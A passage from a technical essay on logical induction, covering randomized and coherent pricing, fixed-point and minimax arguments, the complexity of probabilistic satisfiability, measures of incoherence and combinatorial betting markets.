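The trader never waits forever for a bet to be settled. Whether χ_n is true depends on the result of a finite computation, so the theory either proves or refutes it. The deductive process therefore eventually outputs χ_n or its negation, and the trader detects this once it has run the process for enough steps. It then bets again, so it makes infinitely many bets.

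Finally, until the trader sees the result of its latest bet, that bet may be a loss in some consistent worlds, but the loss is at most 1. Once m earlier bets are settled, the trader's holdings are worth at least m/2 − 1 in every consistent world. Their value never falls below −1 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the prices. The inductor therefore can't satisfy the logical induction criterion.

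Even if every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time, a logical inductor would still need more than polynomial time. This trader can't exploit the 2016 algorithm because simulating it takes too long for a polynomial-time trader. On day n, the algorithm runs the first n traders on its list, each up to its own polynomial time limit, and no single polynomial bounds all those limits.

The argument doesn't rule out an inductor whose running time grows only slightly faster than every polynomial. If the criterion considered only traders that run in time n², an inductor that took n³ or n⁴ steps might be too slow for them to simulate. The trader also has to predict whether the price will be above or below 1/2, which it couldn't do if the inductor drew its prices at random.

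## A trader with a threshold: prices drawn at random

A market maker that draws its price at random can hold off a trader that no fixed price can stop. Take again the trader that buys one share of φ at any price below 0.5 and sells one at 0.5 or above. At every fixed price, it gains at least 1/2 in one of the two outcomes. Now let the market maker toss a fair coin to choose between 0.5 − δ and 0.5, where δ is a small positive number:

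| Price drawn | Trade | Profit if φ is true | Profit if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − δ | buys one share | 0.5 + δ | −0.5 + δ |
| 0.5 | sells one share | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | δ/2 | δ/2 |

The trader's expected profit is δ/2 whether φ is true or false. On day 10, setting δ to 1/512 reduces that profit to 1/1024, the usual tolerance.

Only the expected profit is small. The trader still wins or loses about 1/2 every day, so its total goes up and down like the score in a long series of coin tosses. After 10,000 days, the total will typically be about 50 above or below zero.

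### A distribution in place of a fixed point

The same method works for any number of sentences and any bounded strategy, with or without jumps. Suppose the trader never trades more than B shares of any of m sentences, the market maker draws its list of prices from a grid, and an opponent picks the world. If the opponent first had to reveal the probability of picking each world, the market maker could calculate each sentence's average truth value and set its price to the nearest grid value. With each price within δ of that average, the trader's expected profit would be at most m·B·δ.

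John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a finite game of this kind, it makes no difference which side reveals its probabilities first. So some distribution over the grid keeps the trader's expected profit to at most m·B·δ in every world. The bound for a fixed price was m·(L + B)·δ, where L was the steepness of the strategy. The new bound doesn't depend on L, so the strategy may jump.

A linear program can find the distribution. Its main unknowns are the probabilities of the grid points. The worst world is again the one with the worst truth value for each sentence separately, so the program needs only two inequalities per sentence, one for true and one for false, plus one for the total. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of sentences. With B = 1 and a tolerance of 1/1024, one sentence needs 513 grid points and three sentences need about 3.6 billion.

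In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) use this contrast to divide forecasting procedures into two types. FP procedures find a fixed point in each period and announce a definite forecast. MM procedures solve a minimax problem and draw the forecast at random. FP procedures achieve smoothed calibration, which pools nearby forecasts. If whoever chooses the outcome can't see the draw first, MM procedures achieve classic calibration, which is checked separately for each forecast value.

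The two types also differ in running time. Foster and Hart place smoothed calibration essentially in PPAD because it can be used to find equilibria. Minimax problems take only time polynomial in the size of the problem, which here includes the whole grid.

For a single yes-or-no event, their random procedure is simple. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain using only multiples of 1/10. It has rained on 10 of the 20 days with a forecast of 0.4, so that forecast has been too low by 0.1. It has rained on 9 of the 30 days with a forecast of 0.5, so that forecast has been too high by 0.2. The forecaster then draws 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3, which makes the expected past error of the forecast it uses zero. With steps of 1/N, the average calibration error in the long run is at most 1/(2N), and no procedure restricted to that grid can guarantee less.

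### Smoothing the gambler

In that example the two possible forecasts are neighbours on the grid. Keeping all the possible draws close together is much harder with several prices. If the draws are close and the strategy is continuous, the trader does almost the same thing at each draw, so each is nearly safe as a fixed price. Finding such draws is therefore about as hard as MarketMaker's original task. Foster and Hart prove that m + 1 nearby grid points are enough for m prices, but their proof relies on Brouwer's theorem, and they class the procedure as FP. Their minimax method needs at most m + 3 points, but these may be far apart.

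Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, had already derived random forecasts from continuous ones by smoothing the gambler's strategy:

1. Spread points closely over the space of forecasts.
2. Give each forecast p a set of weights on the points near it. The weights sum to 1 and change continuously with p.
3. Replace the gambler's profit at p with the weighted average of its profits at those points. The result is continuous in p.
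4. Find a forecast p* at which the smoothed gambler can gain almost nothing.
5. Draw one of the points near p*, using the weights as probabilities.

The original gambler's expected profit from this draw equals the smoothed gambler's profit at p*. The threshold trader's points are 0.5 − δ and 0.5, and p* is halfway between them, so each point has weight 1/2.

Step 4 relies on a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz that is closely related to Brouwer's, so smoothing still requires a fixed-point argument. Vovk's forecasts give a probability to every outcome, and each forecast is drawn from at most as many points as there are outcomes. If the outcomes are the possible worlds for ten sentences, that is up to 1,024 points. Foster and Hart's construction with nearby points needs at most 11, because it prices only the ten sentences.

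### Expected variational inequalities

A newer method, from *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025), finds a suitable distribution without listing the grid. The condition on MarketMaker's prices is a special case of a *variational inequality*. Let T(x) be the list of trades at prices x, and let W be the list of truth values in a world. A fixed price list x is safe if the trader's profit, T(x)·(W − x), is at most zero for every W. The newer method instead finds a distribution over x for which the trader's average profit is at most ε for every W.

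They prove that an algorithm can find such a distribution in time polynomial in d and log(B/ε), where d is the number of prices and B bounds the overall size of the trades. For MarketMaker, d is the number of sentences, not the number of worlds, which can be 2^d. With a tolerance of 2^-n, log(1/ε) is proportional to n. The theorem assumes that a program can compute the trades at any prices in time polynomial in d, but it does not require the strategy to be continuous.

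The algorithm builds on one that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden devised for games. In the simplest case, it searches for a list b of average truth values against which the trader would gain at least ε at every price, although no such list exists. To test a candidate b, the program sets the prices equal to b. Every share then costs its average value, so the trader gains nothing and b fails. The trades at b rule out roughly half of the remaining region, because any list that worked would have to make those trades profitable. Once the region is small enough, a small linear program can turn the price lists tested so far into the required distribution.

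For one sentence, this is bisection, except that it can end with a mixture of two prices. Against the threshold trader, the program tests 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, approaching 1/2 from below. Ordinary bisection would never finish, but this program can stop after the ninth test, at 1/2 − 1/512, because an equal mixture of that price and 1/2 meets the tolerance for day 10. The number of tests grows like log(1/ε), as in Perdomo and Recht's count for continuous strategies.

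Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is slow in practice when there are many dimensions. Their alternative adjusts the prices over many rounds in response to the trades, then draws one of the visited price lists at random. The number of rounds is a polynomial in d and m divided by ε², where m is now the number of linear inequalities that define the permitted prices (2d for the cube). Each round requires solving a quadratic program with on the order of d² + m² variables and constraints. If the tolerance on day n is 2^-n, the factor 1/ε² is about a million on day 10 and about a trillion on day 20. If the tolerance is 1/n², the factor is 10,000 on day 10 and 160,000 on day 20.

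*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) improves on this kind of method. After T rounds, the new method's total error is at most proportional to d·√T, so its average error falls to ε after roughly d²/ε² rounds. The paper also proves that for some convex sets, when T is at least of order d⁴, no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor.

### Safe draws can be bad prices

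A distribution can meet this condition even if every price it produces would be very bad on its own. The earlier trader buys q − 1/2 shares of φ and 1/2 − p shares of ψ, where p and q are the prices of φ and ψ. If the market maker draws (p, q) uniformly from the four corners of the unit square, the trader's expected profit is zero in every world, even though each draw prices both sentences at 0 or 1.

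The average of the four corners is the fixed point, p = q = 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that averaging gives a safe fixed price whenever the trader's profit in each world is a convex function of the prices, as it is here. Averaging fails for the threshold trader, because that trader would buy at the average price of 0.5 − δ/2.

A random draw can even make a trader lose on average in every world, which no fixed price can do. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) notes that such solutions may exist. Suppose a trader buys x − 1/2 shares at price x, so it sells at low prices and buys at high ones. If the market maker sets the price to 0 or 1 with equal chance, the trader loses 1/4 on average, whether the sentence is true or false.

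An *expected fixed point* of a map is a weaker notion. It is a distribution whose average stays the same when the map is applied to every point in it. Applying the map k times and drawing one of the first k points at random comes close to this, since one more application changes the average of each price by at most 1/k. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that computing such distributions is, in a sense, necessary for a learner to do nearly as well as if it had changed all its choices by some rule.

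They don't protect a market maker, though. Suppose a trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other. If their prices are 0.4 and 0.5, in either order, the price-adjustment map swaps them. When the two orders are equally likely, the average price change is zero, but only because the trader makes opposite trades in the two cases. It earns 0.01 from either trade in every consistent world.

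### When the truth depends on the draw

All these guarantees assume that the draw doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Let χ be the sentence "the price drawn for χ today is below 0.5". If the draw is 0.5 − δ, χ is true and the threshold trader buys it, gaining 0.5 + δ. If the draw is 0.5, χ is false and the trader sells it, gaining 0.5. Changing the distribution doesn't help, because the trader gains at least 0.5 at every price.

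Zhang and colleagues' general condition replaces the fixed truth values W with a function of the drawn prices, and requires the trader's expected profit to stay within ε for every function in a chosen set. The choice of set limits how the truth values may depend on the prices. Their polynomial-time result covers all linear functions from the permitted prices to themselves. One such function gives a sentence a 1 − x chance of being true when the drawn price is x. Against functions of this kind, the coin toss between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 keeps the threshold trader's expected profit to at most δ.

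If the set contains every reasonable function, drawing prices at random has no advantage over fixing them. The truth values could then always be the ones that suit the trader best at the drawn prices, so at least one price list in the distribution must be safe on its own, and a program could find it by checking each in turn. The problem is therefore PPAD-hard, even when the strategy is linear and ε is constant. If the strategy is discontinuous, there may be no solution, as with χ.

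A sentence about the distribution itself doesn't cause this problem. The truth of "the average of today's price distribution for this sentence is below 0.5" is fixed before the price is drawn, so the expected profit stays at δ/2. Foster and Hart likewise allow outcomes to depend on the forecaster's probabilities, but not on the forecast drawn from them.

### Guarantees that need restating

The definition of a logical inductor concerns one fixed sequence of prices. MarketMaker guarantees that a trader's total profit stays below 1 in every world. If prices are drawn at random, only the expected total profit is guaranteed to stay below 1, and only in a world chosen without knowledge of the draws.

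Vovk turns this into a statement about actual winnings. In his game, a random number generator is a fourth player and draws only after Reality has announced the outcome. Forecaster may bet against the generator, and has a strategy for doing so that keeps Sceptic's capital from ever exceeding (1 + ε) times Forecaster's. So if the generator is fair, a Sceptic that starts with 1 and never risks more than it has reaches 100 with probability at most (1 + ε)/100.

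This still falls short of the logical induction criterion, which depends on the value of the trader's holdings in every consistent world, including worlds chosen after seeing the draws. If the threshold trader bets on a new, unrelated sentence each day, then after any series of draws there is a consistent world where it wins every undecided bet and another where it loses them all. Its possible losses are unbounded, so it doesn't exploit the prices. But a proof for all traders would have to cover worlds chosen after the draws, and bounding the expected profit in each world separately doesn't cover them.

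If prices were random, the theorem that each sentence's price converges could at best hold with probability 1. Theorems about self-knowledge would need a larger change. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor can form accurate beliefs about its own current prices because of continuity. With random prices, it could at best form accurate beliefs about the distributions its current prices are drawn from, but not about the draws.

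Random prices don't make a polynomial-time logical inductor possible either. The earlier argument needed a trader that could compute the day's price in advance, and a trader can't do that when the price is drawn at random. But if the inductor computes an explicit list of possible prices and their probabilities in polynomial time, the trader can compute their average. On day n it bets on the sentence "the average of the day-n price distribution for this sentence is below 1/2", buying one share if the sentence is true and selling one if it is false.

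The trader never loses on a settled bet and gains at least 1/2 on average. As before, it waits for each bet to settle before making another, so it never has more than 1 at risk. If the deductive process also reports the draws, so that every bet eventually settles, the trader's profit grows without limit with probability 1.

### Traders that see samples instead of prices

Garrabrant and colleagues briefly suggest putting the randomness on the trader's side. Traders would no longer see prices but could sample truth values, with each sentence coming out true with a probability equal to its price. The criterion would then require that such traders almost surely fail to exploit the market. The 2016 paper doesn't develop the idea, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so since.

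Sampling would make strategies continuous on average without any special rule. A trader that buys one share if a single sample is false, and sells one if it is true, buys 1 − 2p shares on average at price p. To imitate a threshold at 0.5, it could take many samples and follow the majority. The slope of its average trade at 0.5 is 2 with one sample, 3 with three and about 16 with 101. Because the slope grows only roughly as the square root of the number of samples, a trader with limited time can't produce a jump.

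A fixed price that makes the average trade safe therefore always exists, and a sentence about that price causes no difficulty. Finding the price can still be hard, because the hardness result already holds for linear strategies and samples can reproduce any linear strategy on average. For example, a trader needs only one sample to imitate the trader that encodes matching pennies. The imitating trader buys half a share of φ if ψ comes out true and sells half a share otherwise.

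The paradox also returns if sentences can refer to the samples. An example is the sentence "today's sample for this sentence came out false", at price p. A trader that sees the sample can buy when it comes out false, gaining 1 − p, and sell when it comes out true, gaining p. Its expected profit is (1 − p)² + p², which is at least 1/2 at any price.

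## Prices kept consistent with everything proved so far

Random prices weaken the guarantee of the 2016 algorithm, but one can also strengthen it by requiring the prices to be coherent every day with everything proved so far. MarketMaker doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't use the proofs and allows any combination of prices between 0 and 1. A small change to its price-adjustment map shows that there are always coherent prices at which the trader can't profit, but computing them can be much harder.

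### The coherence polytope

Take the sentences φ, ψ and "φ and ψ". Consistent worlds can give them only four combinations of truth values, and a suitable proof can rule out any one of these:

| φ | ψ | φ and ψ | A proof that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | "φ or ψ" |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | "φ implies ψ" |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | "ψ implies φ" |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | "not (φ and ψ)" |

Each row is a point in the cube of prices, and the coherent price lists are the weighted averages of these points. If the horizontal axes give the prices of φ and ψ, and the vertical axis gives the price of "φ and ψ", then three of the points are corners of the cube's floor and the fourth is the corner of the ceiling above (1, 1). The four points are the corners of a tetrahedron that fills one-sixth of the cube.

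If φ, ψ and "φ and ψ" have prices p, q and r, the four faces of the tetrahedron correspond to four conditions: r is at least 0, at least p + q − 1, at most p, and at most q. For example, if φ has price 0.8 and ψ has price 0.7, a coherent price for "φ and ψ" lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

For any finite list of sentences, the coherent price lists form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner is the list of truth values in some consistent world. New proofs can remove corners but not add them. For the sentences φ, ψ and "φ and ψ", the polytope starts as a tetrahedron. When the deductive process proves "φ implies ψ", it shrinks to a triangle on which φ and "φ and ψ" always have the same price. When the process proves a sentence outright, that sentence is true at every remaining corner, so its price must be exactly 1 from that day on. In the 2016 algorithm, the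 price only has to approach 1 over time.

The requirement concerns only the proofs found so far. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that a distribution coherent with all of Peano arithmetic must give probability 1 to every true statement about the behaviour of computations, so we can't require full coherence from computable approximations. The requirement also covers only the sentences on the day's list. All others still have a price of 0, so the program has to list every sentence it needs to price coherently, even if nobody trades it.

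### Projection onto the polytope

MarketMaker's map adds the trades to the prices and cuts off the results at 0 and 1, which gives the point of the cube nearest to the sum. The new map takes the nearest point of the polytope instead:

V ↦ the point of the polytope nearest to V + T(V).

Taking the nearest point is called *projection*. Suppose φ, ψ and "φ and ψ" are priced at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The last price is 0.3 too low given the other two. Projection changes each price by 0.1, giving 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

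The nearest point is unique, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would also be in the polytope and would be nearer. The projection also varies continuously with the point being projected. The new map is therefore continuous from the polytope to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point V. Since V lies in the polytope, its prices are coherent.

The trader can't profit from them in any consistent world. Suppose it could, in some world W. Its profit there is T(V)·(W − V). Now move a small fraction t of the way from V to W, which doesn't leave the polytope. The squared distance to V + T(V) becomes

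|T(V)|² − 2t·T(V)·(W − V) + t²·|W − V|²,

where the bars denote length. If the profit is positive and t is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the new point is nearer to V + T(V) than V is. But V is a fixed point, so it is the nearest point, and this is a contradiction.

Because V is an average of consistent worlds, the trader's average profit over those worlds is zero. It doesn't profit in any world, so it must break even in every world with positive weight in the average.

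Projection fixes an earlier problem with MarketMaker. Against a trader that always buys one share of φ and one of its negation, MarketMaker accepts only prices that add up to almost 2. With projection, the polytope for these two sentences is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the trades push the prices at a right angle to it, so every coherent pair is a fixed point. At these prices, the trader pays 1 for its two shares and gets 1 back.

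Projecting MarketMaker's prices after it has found a fixed point can let a trader profit. Suppose a trader buys 0.8 − p shares of φ at price p and never trades the negation. MarketMaker's fixed point is 0.8 for φ and 0 for the negation, which the projection changes to 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.9 the trader sells a tenth of a share, which earns 0.09 if φ is false. If the projection is instead part of the map whose fixed point MarketMaker finds, the prices are 0.8 and 0.2, and the trader doesn't trade.

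### Rational prices that are exactly coherent

The fixed point can still be irrational, so the program again has to allow the trader a small profit. It can search through all ways of giving the consistent worlds rational weights that add up to 1. For each candidate, it sets each sentence's price to the weighted average of its truth values and computes the trader's largest profit in any consistent world. It stops when this profit is at most 2^-n.

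The search always ends because the fixed point is a weighted average of worlds, and rational weights can come arbitrarily close to the true weights. Every candidate is an average of consistent worlds, so the prices are exactly coherent even though the weights are rounded.

However, the check is harder than MarketMaker's. MarketMaker can choose each sentence's truth value separately, but the new program has to find the most profitable consistent world, and it needs the day's proofs as an input.

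### Why later proofs do no harm

MarketMaker limits the trader's profit on day i to 2^-i in every world, while the new program limits it only in worlds consistent with the proofs of day i. This weaker limit still keeps the trader's total profit below 1 in any world that is consistent on day n. New proofs only rule worlds out, so such a world was also consistent on every earlier day, and each day's limit applies to it.

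The rest of the 2016 proof shows that if any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too. That part doesn't change, because Budgeter (which caps each trader's losses) and TradingFirm (which merges the traders) already evaluate profits and losses only in consistent worlds. The program therefore produces a logical inductor whose prices are also coherent every day.

The argument depends on the deductive process never withdrawing a proof. Once the process has proved "φ implies ψ", a trader can buy a million shares of "φ and not ψ" at a price of 0. If the process later withdrew the proof, worlds where those shares are worth a million would become consistent again.

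### Linear protocols

The projection argument is older than logical induction. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2005) extended the game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality from one event to many quantities at once. Reality's possible outcomes form a bounded set Y, and Forecaster must choose a point f in the closed convex hull of Y, the smallest closed convex set containing Y. Skeptic announces a continuous function S, and its capital changes by S(f)·(y − f) when the outcome is y. The theorem again states that Forecaster can prevent this capital from growing, and the proof uses a projection onto the convex hull.

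If Y consists of the truth values in consistent worlds, its convex hull is the coherence polytope. Vovk and his coauthors show that for any forecast outside the hull, some bet wins whatever the outcome. This generalizes de Finetti's Dutch book.

Their theorem also covers shapes with curved sides. Suppose Forecaster has to predict a number t, which is between 0 and 1, and its square. The possible outcomes (t, t²) lie on a curve, and the forecasts lie between that curve and the straight line joining its ends. If the forecast for t is 0.5, the forecast for t² has to be between 0.25 and 0.5.

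Such forecasts can also be accurate on average. Vovk and colleagues prove that, against one particular Skeptic, the total error after n rounds is at most √n times the largest distance between two outcomes. If every round brings a new pair φ and ψ, and Reality then reveals whether each is true, that distance is √3 when "φ and ψ" is forecast as a third sentence. After 10,000 rounds, the average forecast for φ is within 0.018 of the fraction of rounds in which φ was true, and the same holds for ψ and for "φ and ψ". Every forecast has also been coherent.

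Vovk and colleagues say that their theorem proves only existence, and they hope for an efficient method guaranteed to find a nearly safe forecast in a given time. The hardness result for games makes it unlikely that such a method exists for every continuous Skeptic, because it would also find Nash equilibria quickly.

### Kosoy's dominant forecasters

Another way to get coherent forecasts is to make each one a probability distribution from the start. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts logical induction in this way to predict an infinite sequence of observations. Each day's forecast is a probability distribution over all infinite sequences that begin with the observations so far.

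A gambler bets by naming a payoff for each possible sequence, and these payoffs may depend continuously on the forecast. The price of the bet is its expected payoff under that forecast. A *dominant forecaster* keeps a gambler's profit bounded if the gambler's possible losses stay bounded. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all.

The main step is to show that for every bet, there is a forecast that gives positive probability only to sequences where the bet pays the most. The bet's price then equals its highest possible payoff, so nobody can profit from it. The proof uses a map that sends each forecast to the set of all distributions concentrated on the sequences where the bet pays the most under that forecast. By an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, this map has a fixed point, which is the required forecast.

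The earlier trader that buys 0.6 − p shares of φ illustrates this. If the price is below 0.6, the trader buys, and its trade pays more if φ is true. The distribution would then have to give φ probability 1, which contradicts the price. A price above 0.6 leads to a similar contradiction. At exactly 0.6 there is no trade, so both outcomes pay the same and the distribution can give φ probability 0.6.

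Kosoy uses the theorem to learn patterns that describe only part of the world. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the others follow no rule. The forecaster becomes confident of the repetition even though it can't predict the other bits. Kosoy also points out that expected values need no special treatment, since a probability distribution defines them directly.

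This approach makes coherence easy to state but doesn't reduce the computation it requires. Kosoy deliberately leaves out computational complexity. A computer also can't write out an arbitrary distribution over infinitely many sequences, while a logical inductor outputs only finitely many rational prices a day.

### Probabilistic satisfiability

Checking whether a given list of prices is coherent is simpler than finding safe coherent prices. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies this problem for *clauses*, which join prime sentences or their negations with "or". Given a list of clauses and a probability for each, the problem is to decide whether some probability distribution over truth assignments gives every clause its stated probability. George Boole first posed the problem, and according to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), others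 rediscovered it several times before Nils Nilsson introduced it to computer science in 1986.

Georgakopoulos and his coauthors prove that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The second part follows from the case where every clause has probability 1. The question is then whether a single truth assignment can make all the clauses true, which is the ordinary satisfiability problem.

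The problem is in NP, though this is less obvious. Any coherent list of m prices can be produced by a distribution over at most m + 1 worlds, even though 100 prime sentences allow 2^100 worlds, far too many to write down. The weights have to satisfy m + 1 linear equations, one for each price and one for the total of 1. If more than m + 1 worlds have positive weight, some weights can be raised and others lowered, without changing any price or the total, until one reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most m + 1 worlds.

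For example, suppose φ and ψ both have price 1/2 because each of the four worlds (combinations of their truth values) has weight 1/4. If we move the weight evenly from the two worlds where φ and ψ differ to the two where they agree, both prices are still 1/2, but only two worlds have positive weight.

For 20 prices, a proof of coherence therefore consists of at most 21 worlds and their weights. The weights are fractions of moderate length, so a program can check the proof quickly. An inductor could publish such a proof with its prices every day.

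The given probabilities can make the problem hard even when the logic is easy. Satisfiability has a fast algorithm if no clause has more than two parts, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that the probabilistic version is still NP-complete. They encode the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ:

1. For each point, write three sentences, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue", with probability 1/3 each.
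2. Give probability 1 to the clauses stating that no point has two colours.
3. Give probability 1 to the clauses stating that no two linked points have the same colour.

If these probabilities are coherent, then every world with positive weight gives each point exactly one colour, because no point has two and the three probabilities add up to 1. Any such world is a valid colouring. Conversely, if there is a valid colouring, rotating its colours gives two more, and giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 shows that the probabilities are coherent. Without the numbers in the first step, the clauses would be trivial to satisfy, by making every colour sentence false.

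Georgakopoulos and colleagues also reduce the problem to a series of questions about trades: given a number of shares of each clause, possibly negative, which world makes the holdings worth the most? Each question is a weighted form of the *maximum satisfiability* problem, and answering on the order of m² log m of them settles whether m prices are coherent. When no clause has more than two parts and the links between prime sentences form a tree, there is a fast way to answer every question, so checking coherence is fast too.

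### Approximate coherence is also hard

Approximate coherence is not in general easier to achieve than exact coherence, even though MarketMaker works with approximate fixed points. If every clause of a formula with m clauses is priced at 1, the prices are coherent when some world makes all the clauses true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every world makes at least one clause false, so any coherent prices for the clauses add up to at most m − 1. The prices of 1 add up to m, so the sum of their absolute differences from any coherent prices is at least 1.

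A program that estimates this total distance with an error below 1/2 would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. Allowing a small error in each price doesn't help much, because at least one price must be wrong by 1/m or more.

The smallest interesting case has four clauses: "φ or ψ", "φ or not ψ", "not φ or ψ", and "not φ or not ψ". Each world makes exactly one of them false, so coherent prices add up to 3. If all four cost 1, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 4 and will owe only 3.

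### Where the difficulty comes from

Finding a coherent list of prices is easy if nothing has been proved and there are no traders. A program can treat every prime sentence as false, work out the truth values of the other sentences from that, and use the results as prices. These prices are coherent because they come from a single world, but they are useless as probabilities, since "1+1=2" would have a price of 0.

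Proofs make even this step hard, because the program has to find a world in which every proved sentence is true. Knowing that the proved sentences are consistent, and therefore that such a world exists, doesn't help. If a fast method always found a world whenever one existed, we could solve the satisfiability problem by running it on any formula until its time limit and checking whether its output makes the formula true.

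A trader can make the task just as hard, even with no proofs and with trades that don't depend on the prices. Suppose it always buys one share of each of a formula's m clauses, and let M be the largest number of these clauses that are true in any one world. To keep the trader's profit within a tolerance of 1/2, the prices must add up to at least M − 1/2. Coherent prices add up to at most M, so rounding their total up to a whole number gives M. Computing M is NP-hard, because M equals m exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

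For the four clauses above, the total has to be between 2.5 and 3. MarketMaker could also stop this trader from profiting by setting every price to 1, but those prices would be incoherent.

Like the result about encoded games, this one concerns a price finder that must handle every strategy. Keeping prices coherent wouldn't make the 2016 algorithm exponentially slower, because Budgeter already goes through all the consistent worlds to calculate each trader's possible losses. The extra difficulty matters to someone who wants to avoid listing the worlds, as in the next section's basketball market, which computes projections with integer programming.

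### Measuring incoherence

A program that can't make its prices fully coherent can still measure how far they are from coherence. One measure is the distance to the nearest coherent list of prices, and another is the largest profit a trader can guarantee. Both are solutions of linear programs, and *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) connected the two.

The limit on the trader determines which distance matches the profit. At the earlier prices of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for φ, ψ and "φ and ψ", a trader that may buy or sell at most one share of each sentence can sell φ and ψ and buy "φ and ψ". It takes in 1.3 and never owes more than 1, so it makes at least 0.3. This equals the distance to the nearest coherent list, measured by adding up the changes to the three prices. If the trader may trade only one share in total, it can trade a third of a share of each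 sentence and make at least 0.1, which equals the distance measured by the largest change to any one price.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the second measure to 15 language models. They asked each model for the probabilities that a stock's return the next day would fall into various ranges. They divided the possible returns into four intervals, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring intervals but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader could make a sure profit of about 0.011 by trading a third of a share of each.

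The average sure profit ranged from about 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. Answers were less coherent when questions covered two stocks together or several days. These measurements took little computation because the events involved few worlds. Even four days of returns have only 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes. The same linear program would have more than a million unknown weights for 20 unrelated prime sentences.

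Andrews and Sarkar stress that low incoherence doesn't show that probabilities are good. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example of calibrated prices that are incoherent. Suppose φ is true half the time, its price is always 0 or 1 and always right, and the price of its negation is always 1/2. Both prices are calibrated because each matches the frequency of its sentence, but they add up to either 1/2 or 3/2 rather than 1.

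Making prices coherent does bring a definite gain in accuracy. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) uses a standard fact about projection: moving to the nearest coherent list lowers the squared distance to any coherent list by at least the square of the distance moved. Every consistent world is itself a coherent list, so the prices become more accurate whichever world is the true one. For the prices 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the projection to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 has these effects:

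| True sentences | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| only φ | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| only ψ | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| all three | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The guaranteed improvement is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, which is exactly the improvement in three of the four worlds. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures incoherence with a class of loss functions more general than squared error and gives conditions under which there is still exactly one nearest coherent list.

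A faster test checks only small groups of sentences. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers traders that can bet on at most k sentences at a time. For a fixed k, a program can find their largest sure profit in polynomial time, because the number of groups is polynomial and each group requires solving only a small linear program. This test catches a sentence and its negation whose prices don't add up to 1, or a conjunction priced higher than one of its parts.

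Such a test can miss contradictions spread over many sentences. If all four of the clauses built from φ and ψ cost 1, any three of them are coherent, because some world makes those three true. Only a trader that can bet on all four has a sure profit. With ten prime sentences instead of two, there are 1,024 such clauses, each containing every prime sentence or its negation. If they all cost 1, no test on fewer than all 1,024 finds the contradiction.

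## A basketball betting market with 2^63 outcomes

Keeping prices coherent is hard in the worst case, but the problems that come up in practice may be easier. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) tested this on bets about the 2010 NCAA tournament, the American college basketball championship. 64 teams play six knockout rounds, and the 63 games have 2^63 possible combinations of results, or about 9 × 10^18. Yahoo ran a play-money market, Predictalot, where people could bet on statements such as "Duke wins exactly 3 games" or "Duke wins more games than Cornell".

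### Why separate prices contradict one another

If Duke and Cornell both won their first four games, they would meet in the fifth round, so at most one of them could win five or more. Suppose separate markets price "Duke wins at least five games" at 0.6 and the same statement about Cornell at 0.5. A trader who sells one share of each takes in 1.1 and will owe at most 1.

Such riskless profits, called *arbitrage*, also occur in markets with real money. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimate that traders on the betting platform Polymarket made about $40 million from inconsistent prices over the year studied.

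### Prices from a cost function

A logical inductor sells any number of shares at its listed price, whereas many automated betting markets raise the price as they sell. These markets use a *cost function* C, which depends on the number of shares sold so far, and charge each buyer the amount by which the purchase increases C. In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan prove that any market meeting a few intuitive conditions must set its prices with a convex cost function.

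The best-known example is Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule. If exactly one of n outcomes will happen, and the market maker has sold q_1, ..., q_n shares of them, then

C = b·ln(e^(q_1/b) + ... + e^(q_n/b)).

The price of an outcome is its term in this sum divided by the whole sum. The constant b controls how slowly prices move.

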